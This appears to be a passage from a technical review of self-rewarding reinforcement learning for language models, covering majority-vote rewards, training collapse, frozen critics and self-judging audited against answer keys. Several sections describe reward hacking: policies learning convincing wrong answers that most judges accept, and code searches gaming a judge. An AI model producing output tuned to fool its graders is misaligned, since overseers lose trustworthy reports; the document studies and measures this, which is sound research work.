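Suppose the model attempts a problem 20 times. Eight solutions (40%) reach the right answer, seven (35%) share the same wrong answer, and the other five reach various other answers. The right answer wins the vote, and the average reward is 0.4. Each right solution has an advantage of +0.6 and every other solution has −0.4, the same as if the loop had used an answer key.

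On a second problem, eight solutions give the same wrong answer and seven are right. The wrong answer now has the advantage of +0.6, and training makes all seven right solutions less likely. The table shows both problems over three rounds, assuming for simplicity that each round doubles the odds of the winning answer.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning answer's share, both problems | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% |
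| Right answer's share, first problem | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% |
| Right answer's share, second problem | 35% | 25% | 16% | 9% |
| Average accuracy | 37.5% | 41% | 44% | 47% |

Average accuracy rises towards 50%, because the seed model's vote was right on one of the two problems. The reward rises equally on both, so it can't be used to detect that training is reinforcing a wrong answer on the second. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and then gets a larger share of the next vote.

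If problems did not influence each other, training could not raise accuracy above that of the seed model's majority vote. But skills can carry over between problems. If practice on other problems makes the right answer to the second problem more common than the wrong one, the vote flips and training starts to help. This is why the fourth of the five tests is whether a trained model's single answers beat the seed model's majority vote.

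### Does training beat the seed model's vote?

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's problems without the answers, then tested them on the same problems. The model wrote 64 solutions to each problem for the vote, and training used 32 of them. The benchmarks included AIME 2024, which has 30 hard competition problems, AMC, which has easier ones, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science.

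| Accuracy before → after | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

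These are large gains, especially for the Qwen mathematics models. The 7B model also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, so it did not simply memorize its own answers. Its learning curve on MATH-500 came close to that of a run trained on the true answers.

Zuo and colleagues report that after training, the 1.5B model's average single-answer accuracy on AMC was more than 20 points above the seed model's 16-sample vote. The trained 7B model's single answers beat its seed's 64-sample vote on every benchmark they checked. The vote on AMC also became more accurate during training, so in this run the critic improved on a fixed set of problems, as bootstrapping requires.

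The seed's vote may have been an unusually low baseline, though. If the 1.5B model's AMC accuracy ended near the 48.9% in the table, its original vote was right less than 29% of the time, hardly more often than its average single answer, and voting normally helps more than that. On AIME 2024, the 7B model's vote started at 37%, and its final accuracy of 40.2% is higher by about one problem out of 30.

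The 1.5B seed model probably failed many easy problems for reasons other than mathematics, such as rambling on past its answer. On MATH-500, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, accuracy on those problems was 71.2% and the average length was 624 tokens. Fixing a fault like rambling could lift accuracy well above the seed's vote without adding any mathematical ability. Accuracy rose 45.4 points on the easiest problems but 16.8 points on the hardest, where ability matters more.

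Zuo and colleagues also checked the critic against the answer key. At the start of the 7B model's AIME run, the vote was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. They call this a "lucky hit". This happens because, when the vote is wrong, solutions with a different wrong answer still correctly receive a reward of 0.

But this 92% is raw agreement, which is high here mainly because most of the answers are wrong. Suppose 10% of the solutions to a problem are right, and the winning answer is wrong with 16.6% of the vote, the average share of the most common answer before training. The critic wrongly rejects the 10% and wrongly accepts the 16.6%, so 73% of its verdicts are correct. But its true-positive rate is zero and its false-positive rate is 18%, which gives a discrimination of −0.18, and training on these rewards makes the right answer rarer.

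The benefit of scattered mistakes also shrinks during training. Once every solution to a problem gives the same answer, the rewards on that problem are all correct or all incorrect, depending on whether that answer is right. In the AIME run, the vote was rarely right on more than half the problems.

### Rise and collapse on a large training set

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward for longer runs on larger sets of problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 12,000 MATH problems, 919 older AIME problems and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems. At every step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The researchers tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, none of which it had trained on.

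On MATH and the older AIME problems, the loop matched training with true answers. On DAPO, its performance matched at first, but peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Training with true answers continued to improve the model, and the loop's peak was about 75% of the final performance that training reached. On all three training sets, the loop's peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's.

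The model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped just as its accuracy fell. Its output also diverged sharply from the original model's. After 1,200 steps, it answered every problem with incoherent text followed by a final answer of 1.

Ending every solution in 1 is an optimal policy for the reward, because every vote is then unanimous and every solution earns the maximum. In terms of the earlier measures, the critic accepts all answers, right or wrong, so its discrimination is zero and the judge–truth gap is nearly 100 points. Repeated problems cannot explain the decline on DAPO, because 600 steps cover only 9,600 problems and the decline began before the model had seen the whole collection once. On MATH, a similar collapse came after more than two passes.

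The loop did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 itself, as in TTRL. The model settled on one answer for nearly every problem and then stopped changing. When all the solutions to a problem give the same answer, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem no longer affects the weights. A large collection keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ, and answering 1 to everything is one way to make them agree. Stability on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a loop can run indefinitely.

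On such small test sets, Shafayat and colleagues also compared the model's majority vote after training with the original model's vote, and they describe the gain as relatively limited. This tests the critic more directly than comparing single answers after training with the vote before it, and the result is less impressive than TTRL's.

Their most useful experiment for studying bootstrapping used a frozen critic. The original model voted on every problem once, and the policy trained on those fixed labels. It performed about as well as a policy trained with constantly updated votes, and training was much more stable. In this setting, updating the critic brought no clear benefit and made collapse more likely. J-Zero gave the opposite result, but its Judge learned from pairs that the designers had ordered by a rule, so it received information that a vote does not contain.

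Shafayat and colleagues tried two other ways to avoid the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked, as measured with true answers for 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems. This works, but the choice of checkpoint then depends on an oracle. The other was to train on only the easiest third of the problems. Selecting these problems by the size of the winning vote needs no answer key. The model trained for three passes without collapsing and reached about the same accuracy as one trained on all of DAPO with true answers.

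Training on the easy subset may avoid collapse partly because the model soon has little left to learn from it. In the version that selected problems by the original model's true success rate, the reward quickly rose to around 0.9, which leaves few disagreements to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues caution that the model could still collapse with more training. They repeated the main experiments on a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and again saw a collapse on all of DAPO but not on the easy third.

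### New questions and shakier labels

*R-Zero* (2025) removes the fixed collection of problems. One copy of a model writes questions, and another copy answers them and trains on its own majority answers. The loop rewards the question-writer for problems that the solver answers inconsistently, because the solver learns nothing from a problem it always answers the same way. Over successive rounds, the questions get harder and the majority answers used as labels become less accurate.

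Some fall is expected because the solver's vote is least reliable on problems where its answers disagree. If each solution has a 40% chance of reaching the right answer and a 35% chance of reaching the most common wrong one, a vote among 64 solutions picks the right answer only about two times in three. If the chance of reaching the right answer were 70%, the vote would almost never be wrong. The question-writer's reward therefore favours problems that are informative but also more likely to be mislabelled.

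The questions change between rounds, so falling label accuracy does not prove that the critic is getting worse. Having every saved solver vote on every round's questions, as in the checkpoint grid, would separate the two causes. The fall matters for training whatever its cause, because the loop rewards a wrong answer on every mislabelled question.

### Confidence as the reward

A vote requires answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, instead rewarded the model for being certain about the tokens it writes. At each position, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. It is more certain when one token has a 95% chance than when two have 50% each. A reward based on this certainty needs no final answer, so it could apply to proofs or essays as well as to numerical problems.

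This works as long as the model is usually more certain when it is right. But training on certainty can raise it everywhere, including on wrong solutions and on text that is merely predictable. Accuracy rises at first and declines later in training. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that collapse is frequent among similar label-free methods, and attributes it to a reward that comes from the same model and a single view of the problem. Its remedy adds a second view of the data and separates the reward from the current policy, much as the frozen votes did.

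In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank training signals by strength, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that researchers have demonstrated larger improvements with stronger signals.

### Random rewards and the Qwen models

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a control experiment that changes how all these results should be interpreted. Some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when trained with rewards that were random or that favoured wrong answers. The finding did not extend to every model family, and Shafayat and colleagues likewise describe it as applying to "some LLMs".

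A random reward carries no information about which solutions are right. In the simplest form of the algorithm, its average effect on the model is zero, because every solution is equally likely to receive a positive advantage. Any consistent gain must therefore come from something else in the training, such as details of the update rule that favour behaviour that is already common in the model. If a model can solve a problem but often writes its solution in an unhelpful form, strengthening its most common behaviour could be enough to raise its score.

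A higher score after training on a model's own votes therefore does not show that the votes supplied useful information. Researchers need a second run with the same model, problems and number of steps but with random rewards, and only the difference between the two runs is evidence for the critic. The early match between votes and true answers in the DAPO run is also less informative than it looks, because if part of the gain needs no correct rewards, a poor critic and an answer key can produce similar curves at the start.

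This control matters most for models like the two Qwen2.5-Math models in TTRL, which had the paper's largest gains on MATH-500, at 36.7 and 40.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B gained 15.1 points, four other Llama and Mistral models gained between 5.4 and 17.7, and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct gained 10.1. These smaller gains are probably a better guide to what voting can add, although they too lack a random-reward control. They also make it unlikely that the whole effect is specific to Qwen.

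### Attempts to repair the vote

Several later methods keep the majority vote but rely on it less. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that majority voting discards most of the information in the samples. An answer that wins with 40% of the vote is labeled correct just like one that wins with 95%, although the second is usually much more likely to be right. The paper proves that the resulting reward cannot carry more information about correctness than the original solutions.

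*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore accepts a majority answer as correct only when the consensus is strong. When it is weak, the method can still use negative labels to rule answers out. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole distribution of answers and penalizes overconfident solutions and problems with low consistency. Both approaches should reduce the damage on problems like the 40–35 split. They offer less protection when 80% of the solutions share the same mistake, because a filter based on agreement would accept the wrong answer as a safe label.

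*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies majority votes as labels for DPO and notes that the field lacks a formal account of when they are reliable. Even a good estimate of reliability could only identify which labels to ignore during training. Correcting a wrong majority answer requires further evidence about the right one.

*Beyond Majority Voting* groups a model's solutions by final answer, summarizes one from each group and asks the model which is most plausible. A minority answer can then win if its reasoning looks better. In the paper's own tests, this method produces more accurate labels than majority voting, but it depends on the model's judgement, like the prompted critics in earlier sections. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead checks solutions with an outside tool, which can overturn a popular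 wrong answer. The tool is also a new source of supervision, so any improvement no longer comes from the model alone.

### A frozen critic as the only reward

A frozen critic can also be a trained network instead of a set of saved votes. Li and colleagues developed this approach in September 2026 with the mathematics critic from the checkpoint-grid example. Their method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), uses the critic as the only source of reward while the policy trains. Their three main runs used no answer labels at this stage, but the critic had already been trained on a great many.

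Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 45,000 worked solutions. They then trained it for 800 steps with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a policy together with a network that predicts its reward. An answer checker supplied the rewards, so the reward-predicting network learned from 563,200 solutions labelled right or wrong. They froze this network and used it as the critic. The policy for the next stage came from step 700 of the same run, so it had also learned from the labels.

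The critic's score $v$ estimates the chance that a solution is correct. Among solutions with the same outcome, however, it gave longer ones lower scores. Li and colleagues used another 512 labelled solutions to estimate a correction $b(\ell)$ for length $\ell$ and to choose a cut-off. The reward is

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v - b(\ell) > 0.5215 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

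and it agreed with the answer checker on 93.4% of those 512 solutions. In the comparison run, supervised PPO continued from the same policy and critic with the answer checker as its reward and kept updating the critic.

RFPO performed about as well as supervised PPO. On AIME 2026, accuracy rose from 21.2% to a peak of 25.0% in the supervised run and to an average peak of 25.7% across the three label-free runs. A separate test after 300 steps, with 16 solutions per problem, gave 21.7% for both methods and 21.0% for the starting policy. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy was 41.8% for the supervised run, 41.1% for one label-free run and 40.0% for the starting policy.

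The supervised run barely improved, so matching it was not a demanding test. On AIME 2026, the difference between 21.0% and 21.7% is about three correct solutions out of 480. The peaks are the best of about 30 noisy measurements, and by the end of the runs both methods were back near their starting accuracy. The results show that the frozen critic did not make the policy worse over 300 steps, but they cannot show how much it could improve a policy with more room to improve.

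Li and colleagues also checked whether the critic's ranking got worse as the policy changed. At intervals, they compared the critic's scores for the policy's own solutions with the answer checker's verdicts. The AUC slopes were +0.002 per 100 steps for the supervised run's solutions, +0.001 for a run with half the labels, and +0.001 and −0.006 for two of the three label-free runs. None of these slopes differed significantly from zero.

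This does not meet the standard set out earlier for establishing that the critic was flat. The statistics for the −0.006 slope imply a standard error of about 0.0076, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.02 to +0.01 per 100 steps. The AUC could therefore have fallen by about 0.06 over 300 steps, which is more than the 0.05 that the critic's pooled AUC gained between steps 100 and 900 of its supervised training. These slopes also use pooled AUC, which makes this critic look better than it is.

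The acceptance rate did drift. At the start of the label-free runs, the critic accepted 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points more solutions than were correct. By step 300, this judge–truth gap grew to about 5 points, while the policy's true success rate on the training problems rose by only 1 or 2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the fixed cut-off let through more false positives as the policy moved towards solutions the critic scored highly. In the run where the answer checker replaced the critic on a random half of the solutions, the gap ended at 1.3 points.

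The yes-or-no form of the reward seems to have kept this drift small. When Li and colleagues used the length-corrected score directly as the reward, accuracy on AIME 2026 reached 29.2%, the highest in any of their runs, and then dropped to 16.2%. The policy had learned to write longer solutions that repeated their answer 68 times, up from about 2 at the start. In an earlier experiment with the uncorrected score and a different policy and critic, the policy made its solutions 73% shorter within 100 steps. Its average accuracy on two benchmarks fell by 17 points, and the loss reached 32 points by step 230.

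## A self-judge audited with a hidden answer key

In loops that reward votes or confidence, the model never grades an answer it has read. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) returns to the original arrangement, in which it does, and tests it on school mathematics, where an answer key can check every verdict. After self-graded training, the share of the policy's answers that the critic accepted had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, but the share that were correct had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%.

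### The loop and the audit

In the main runs, Qwen3-4B was both policy and critic. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from the GSM8K training set. It then scored each answer's correctness from 0 to 1 without seeing the answer key. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. If a question had both an accepted and a rejected answer, the two became a preference pair for training the model with DPO. Most runs lasted two rounds, and one set of runs lasted five.

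Zhou turned off the policy's thinking mode and told it to return only a final answer and a short trace of its working. Being unable to reason at length largely explains why the policy got only a fifth of the problems right. The same model solves 93% of them when it has to work out its own answers as a critic.

For the audit, the model answered the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, and a program compared its final answers with the key. The key never appeared in a prompt and was not used in training.

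### More accepted answers, but no more right ones

| Qwen3-4B on the test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the critic accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are right | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Judge–truth gap, in points | 50.7 | 73.6 |
| False-positive rate | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Discrimination | 0.313 | 0.059 |

The critic was poor from the start, accepting almost two-thirds of wrong answers. It accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, so it got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones only because it accepted more wrong ones. This decline was not visible in the loop's own scores, which improved steadily.

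Zhou ran a control that used the answer key instead of the critic to choose the preferred answers. Accuracy rose by three points and the critic's approval did not inflate. DPO on mathematics answers therefore doesn't make this critic more lenient by itself. The inflation comes from training the policy to produce answers the critic approves.

When the critic shares weights with the model it grades, it can accept more answers over training because it has become laxer or because the answers have become more convincing. Zhou checked this by having a frozen critic grade answers from before and after training, a comparison along one row of the checkpoint grid. The frozen critic also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from after training, so the answers themselves had changed.

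A wrong answer that convinces a judge can contain an ordinary mistake. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a follow-up with other models, gives an example in which three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge scored the solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

### The gap and its ceiling

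The judge–truth gap is the wrong answers accepted minus the right answers rejected, each as a share of all answers. With $a$ for the policy's accuracy and FNR for the false-negative rate (one minus the true-positive rate), it is

$$\text{gap} = (1 - a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR}$$

Before training, $a$ is 0.209, FPR is 0.651 and FNR is 0.036, so the gap is 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. This matches the difference between acceptance and accuracy in the table. Almost all of the gap comes from wrong answers that the critic accepted.

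The figures after training are less consistent with each other. The formula gives 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.716, but acceptance minus accuracy is 0.736. With a false-positive rate of 0.906, acceptance would be only 92.5% even if the critic had accepted every right answer, but Zhou reports 93.8%. The most likely explanation is that the error rates come from one training run and the acceptance rate is an average of three. The two-point discrepancy is small compared with the change in these figures during training.

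The gap is largest when the critic accepts everything, which makes FPR equal to 1 and FNR equal to 0. Therefore

$$\text{gap} \le 1 - a$$

No data could violate this bound, because it only restates that a critic can't accept more than 100% of answers, so Zhou is wrong to call it falsifiable. It still shows how much room a policy has to inflate its score. In the main experiment, the gap rose from 64% of the bound to 92%.

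The ceiling also helps in comparing models of different sizes, which Zhou audited on 128 questions with three runs each.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy, before → after | Acceptance after | Gap after | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.0% → 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 | 84.1 |
| 4B | 30.5% → 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 | 70.1 |
| 8B | 32.0% → 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| 14B | 42.2% → 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 | 60.9 |

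The 14B model has the smallest gap, but that gap is 87% of its ceiling, the same share as for the 4B model. The 14B model gave fewer wrong answers that its critic could mark as right, and the critic was no better at catching them. With so few questions, none of the changes in accuracy is distinguishable from zero.

### Why other judges accept the same errors

Other models also accepted many of the policy's wrong answers, which suggests that the policy had not just found a quirk of its own critic. Zhou gave the answers to three judges that were not used in training. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers from before training and 57% of those from after it, and Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from 76% to 92%. Qwen3-14B, which is 3.5 times the policy's size, accepted 77% of the wrong answers from after training.

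Requiring unanimity among the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges hardly helped. All three accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. Llama alone accepted 57%, so the other two judges caught very little that it missed. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.57 × 0.92).

Zhou's explanation is that a judge who reads a finished answer responds to how plausible it looks. Let $s$ be the plausibility of a wrong answer, and $q_i(s)$ the probability that judge $i$ accepts it. Suppose that every $q_i$ rises with $s$, and that the judges' remaining errors are independent once $s$ is fixed. Any voting rule that accepts an answer when all the judges do then satisfies

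$$\Pr(\text{accept} \mid s) \ge \prod_i q_i(s)$$

When three judges each accept 90% of wrong answers at some level of plausibility, all three accept 73% of them. If each accepts 99%, all three accept 97%. A policy rewarded for looking right moves towards answers that every judge accepts, and recombining the judges' votes can't reveal the errors there. The argument assumes the judges share one scale of plausibility. This assumption fits Gemma better than Llama, whose false-positive rate rose by only nine points.

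Using the unanimous panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41.2% to 73.3% and lowered its discrimination from 0.357 to 0.061. The policy's accuracy did not change. A 14B judge outside the panel also went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%, so what the policy had learned worked on more than the judges it trained against.

Judges share many errors even when nobody has optimized the answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using pairs of answers with trusted labels. Correlated errors reduce the effective number of judges by the same formula that applies to several answers to one prompt. Ten judges built from five open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91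 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The paper warns that the effective number summarizes lost information and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Established methods for weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost to shared errors.

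Wang found weaker transfer than Zhou. Wang trained policies against Qwen judges, then had Llama 3.2 3B grade the wrong answers that had fooled them. Wang measured transfer as the rise in Llama's false-positive rate, as a share of the largest possible rise. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.36 for answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges. For the weakest judge, it was 0.05 with one policy and −0.18 with the other, so answers that fool a weak judge evidently don't always fool a different one.

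### Making the critic answer first

Zhou's critic had instructions to solve each problem independently before grading, but it could already see the policy's answer. A stronger prompt included instructions to recompute the answer and reject the candidate when uncertain, but the critic still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

The remedy was to make the critic write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accept only if the two matched. In an audit of 128 questions, this commit-first critic, which could see the policy's answer throughout, had a false-positive rate of 1.2%, or about one wrong answer accepted. Its own answer was right 97% of the time.

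The full test set provides better evidence. The critic solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the verdict again depended on whether the two answers matched. The critic accepted 97% of right answers, 1.2% of wrong answers from before training, and 1.0% of wrong answers from after training, for a discrimination of 0.96. Having the critic commit to its own answer first also raised the discrimination of a Llama 3.1 8B critic from 0.08 to 0.91.

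Zhou attributes the improvement to the order of events, arguing that a candidate answer anchors a critic that hasn't produced its own. But commit-first judging also stops the model from giving the verdict, whereas under the recompute prompt it can still reason its way into accepting a mismatch. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

Matching puts a limit on the false-positive rate. Write $S$ for the critic's answer, $A$ for the policy's and $A^*$ for the correct one. If $A$ is wrong and $S$ matches it, then $S$ must be wrong too:

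$$\text{FPR} = \Pr(S = A \mid A \ne A^*) \le \Pr(S \ne A^* \mid A \ne A^*)$$

The right-hand side is the critic's own error rate on the questions that the policy got wrong. If the critic reaches its answer independently of the candidate, Zhou can estimate that rate from the critic's accuracy when it solves problems without seeing a candidate. At 93% accuracy, the limit is about 7%. The measured rate is lower because a wrong critic must also reach the same wrong answer as the policy.

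The recompute prompt's 71.9% is ten times this limit, so the critic can't have reached those verdicts by solving the problems independently. Zhou calculates from the excess of 0.649 that the critic's answer must have taken at least $2 \times 0.649^2 = 0.84$ nats, or 1.2 bits, of information from the candidate.

The bound is less reassuring as the policy improves. Suppose the critic fails on 70 questions out of 1,000 and the policy also gets all of those wrong. When the policy fails on 800 questions, the critic is wrong on about 9% of them, but once the policy fails on only 100, the critic is wrong on 70% of them. A critic that shares the policy's weights will probably fail on many of the same questions, and Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would loosen the bound.

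Commit-first judging also needs a critic that can do the task. Zhou tested this on programming, without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, a critic selected the one it rated highest, and hidden unit tests served as the oracle. When the model judged its own work, increasing the number of programs to choose from from 1 to 16 widened the judge–truth gap for the chosen program from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

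| Gap when choosing from 16 programs | Ordinary judging | Commit-first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B as critic | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 0.225 |

Most of the 1.7B critic's own solutions were wrong, and requiring its judgments to agree with them widened the gap. The 8B critic improved, but increasing the size to 14B brought no further gain, and a gap of more than 0.2 remained.

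In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the remedy with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs, and a search repeatedly kept the two best of each batch of eight. Half of each program's score came from unit tests that the search could see, and half came from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted a program as gaming the evaluation if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests.

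One task was to write a program that merges overlapping intervals. With ordinary judging, 90 of 96 programs gamed the evaluation in the first run and 93 of 96 in the second. They merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. Commit-first judging reduced both counts to zero.

On a second task, reading durations written as text, it raised the counts from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Opus had committed to a program that accepted malformed input and passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests. In one run, the search settled on programs that passed exactly that share of the hidden tests, while the evaluation score was 0.99.

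The success on intervals may have been partly luck. In separate trials, Opus solved that task in only one of three attempts, so in another run it could have committed to a faulty solution. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three attempts, and as an ordinary judge it was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs. Gozel therefore recommends testing whether a critic can do a task before relying on its committed answer. The study covered only four tasks, two of which showed no gaming under any condition. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

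### An honest reward and a flat policy

Zhou then trained the 4B model again, using the blind critic's verdicts as the reward and keeping everything else the same. The blind critic accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, and its discrimination was between 0.91 and 0.95. On the same questions, the ordinary critic's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. The blind critic therefore kept the reward reliable throughout training, but the policy's accuracy barely changed.

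This result matters for bootstrapping because almost every critic in the earlier experiments was less accurate than this one. The critic's rewards were nearly faultless when checked against the oracle, but neither the policy nor the critic improved, and the run fails the first two of the five tests. A self-rewarding loop therefore needs a policy that can learn from the critic's verdicts as well as a reliable critic.

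The critic could solve 93% of problems of this kind, while the policy, limited to a short trace, solved about a fifth. DPO on pairs of the policy's own answers can make its occasional correct answers more frequent, but it doesn't give the policy the intermediate steps that let the critic solve most of the rest.

Honest verdicts may still be useful. With two rounds of 128 questions each, this recipe had little chance of producing a large gain from any reward. Even when the answer key supplied the reward, accuracy rose by only three points. A longer run that lets the policy reason could turn out differently.

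### How far the finding extends

The most serious limitation is that the model's reasoning was suppressed. This kept the policy's accuracy low, which left many wrong answers for the critic to accept. When Zhou let the model write a chain of thought, the judge–truth gap was 0.086, about an eighth of the headline gap.

That smaller gap may reflect a more accurate policy rather than a better critic. If a policy is right 90% of the time, the gap can't exceed 0.10 even when the critic accepts every answer, so the false-positive rate is the figure to compare. However, accepting wrong answers also does less practical harm when the model already solves most of its problems.

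The main training experiments cover only grade-school mathematics, but Zhou reports the same weakness in judging on programming problems and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B accepted about 45% of its own wrong programs before any training.

The inflation also does not occur in every run. Zhou repeated the whole loop five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and critic, using a different random seed each time. Acceptance started at 65% and rose to 81%, 86% and 82% in three runs, with accuracy unchanged. In the other two it ended at 60% and 64%, and the false-positive rate did not rise. With only five runs, the true frequency of inflation could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Answers grew longer in the three runs where acceptance rose but not in the other two, so length might serve as a simple warning sign.

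*More Convincing, Not More Correct* is a preprint by a single author, so outside confirmation is valuable. Wang's study comes closest to a replication, and it addresses the preprint's main weakness because its policies wrote out worked solutions. Wang used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K. The reward came from a separate, frozen judge that saw the solution but no answer key. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each.

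Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. With a 3B Qwen judge, for example, acceptance for the smaller policy rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Accuracy never rose by more than four points in any combination, and with a 1B OLMo 2 judge the smaller policy's accuracy fell to 2%. The judges never changed, so changes in the policy alone were enough to inflate acceptance.

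Training on true labels raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges explain why it failed to improve when trained with them. True labels produced no detectable gain for the smaller policy, so its flat accuracy under the judges is weak evidence against them. Zhou's three-point control leaves room for doubt for the same reason.

Wang also measured the accuracy of the policy's most likely answer separately from that of its random samples. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the accuracy of sampled answers had risen by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger, but the accuracy of their most likely answers had hardly changed. Training had only made the models give the answers that were already most likely more often, an effect known as sharpening.

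The quality of the judge mattered more in these runs than Zhou's results suggest. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to accept fewer wrong answers at the end. A 7B Qwen judge finished with a false-positive rate of about 50%, compared with 76 to 99% for the others. Wang did not test commit-first judging. Wang's paper is another single-author preprint, and Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 did all the computations and wrote the manuscript.

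*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (2025) reports an earlier counterexample, in which the critic kept up with the oracle. Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With some judging prompts, the critic's verdicts stayed in line with a formal checker throughout training, while with others they diverged as the policy learned to exploit the prompts. Countdown solutions are unusually easy to judge, because checking one takes only a little arithmetic, while finding one takes a search.

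Many tasks have neither an easy check nor a single final answer that a critic could commit to. Zhou leaves open whether an opponent that points out errors would help on such tasks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind report that adding a debate opponent made a policy less likely to fool its judge during reinforcement learning. The opponent gives the judge a reason to doubt an answer that looks right without the judge having to solve the task first.

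## Self-generated supervision against oracle supervision on logic puzzles

Researchers can measure how much a critic's errors limit a self-rewarding model's improvement by training two copies of the model on its own answers, one with the critic's labels and the other with an oracle's. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) did this with logic puzzles in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, went from solving 31.0% of the puzzles to 40.7% after one round of training on its own verdicts, and to 46.6% when that round used true labels instead.

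### Knights and Knaves

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which. In an example from Rashtchian, Qi and colleagues' conference slides for the same paper, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

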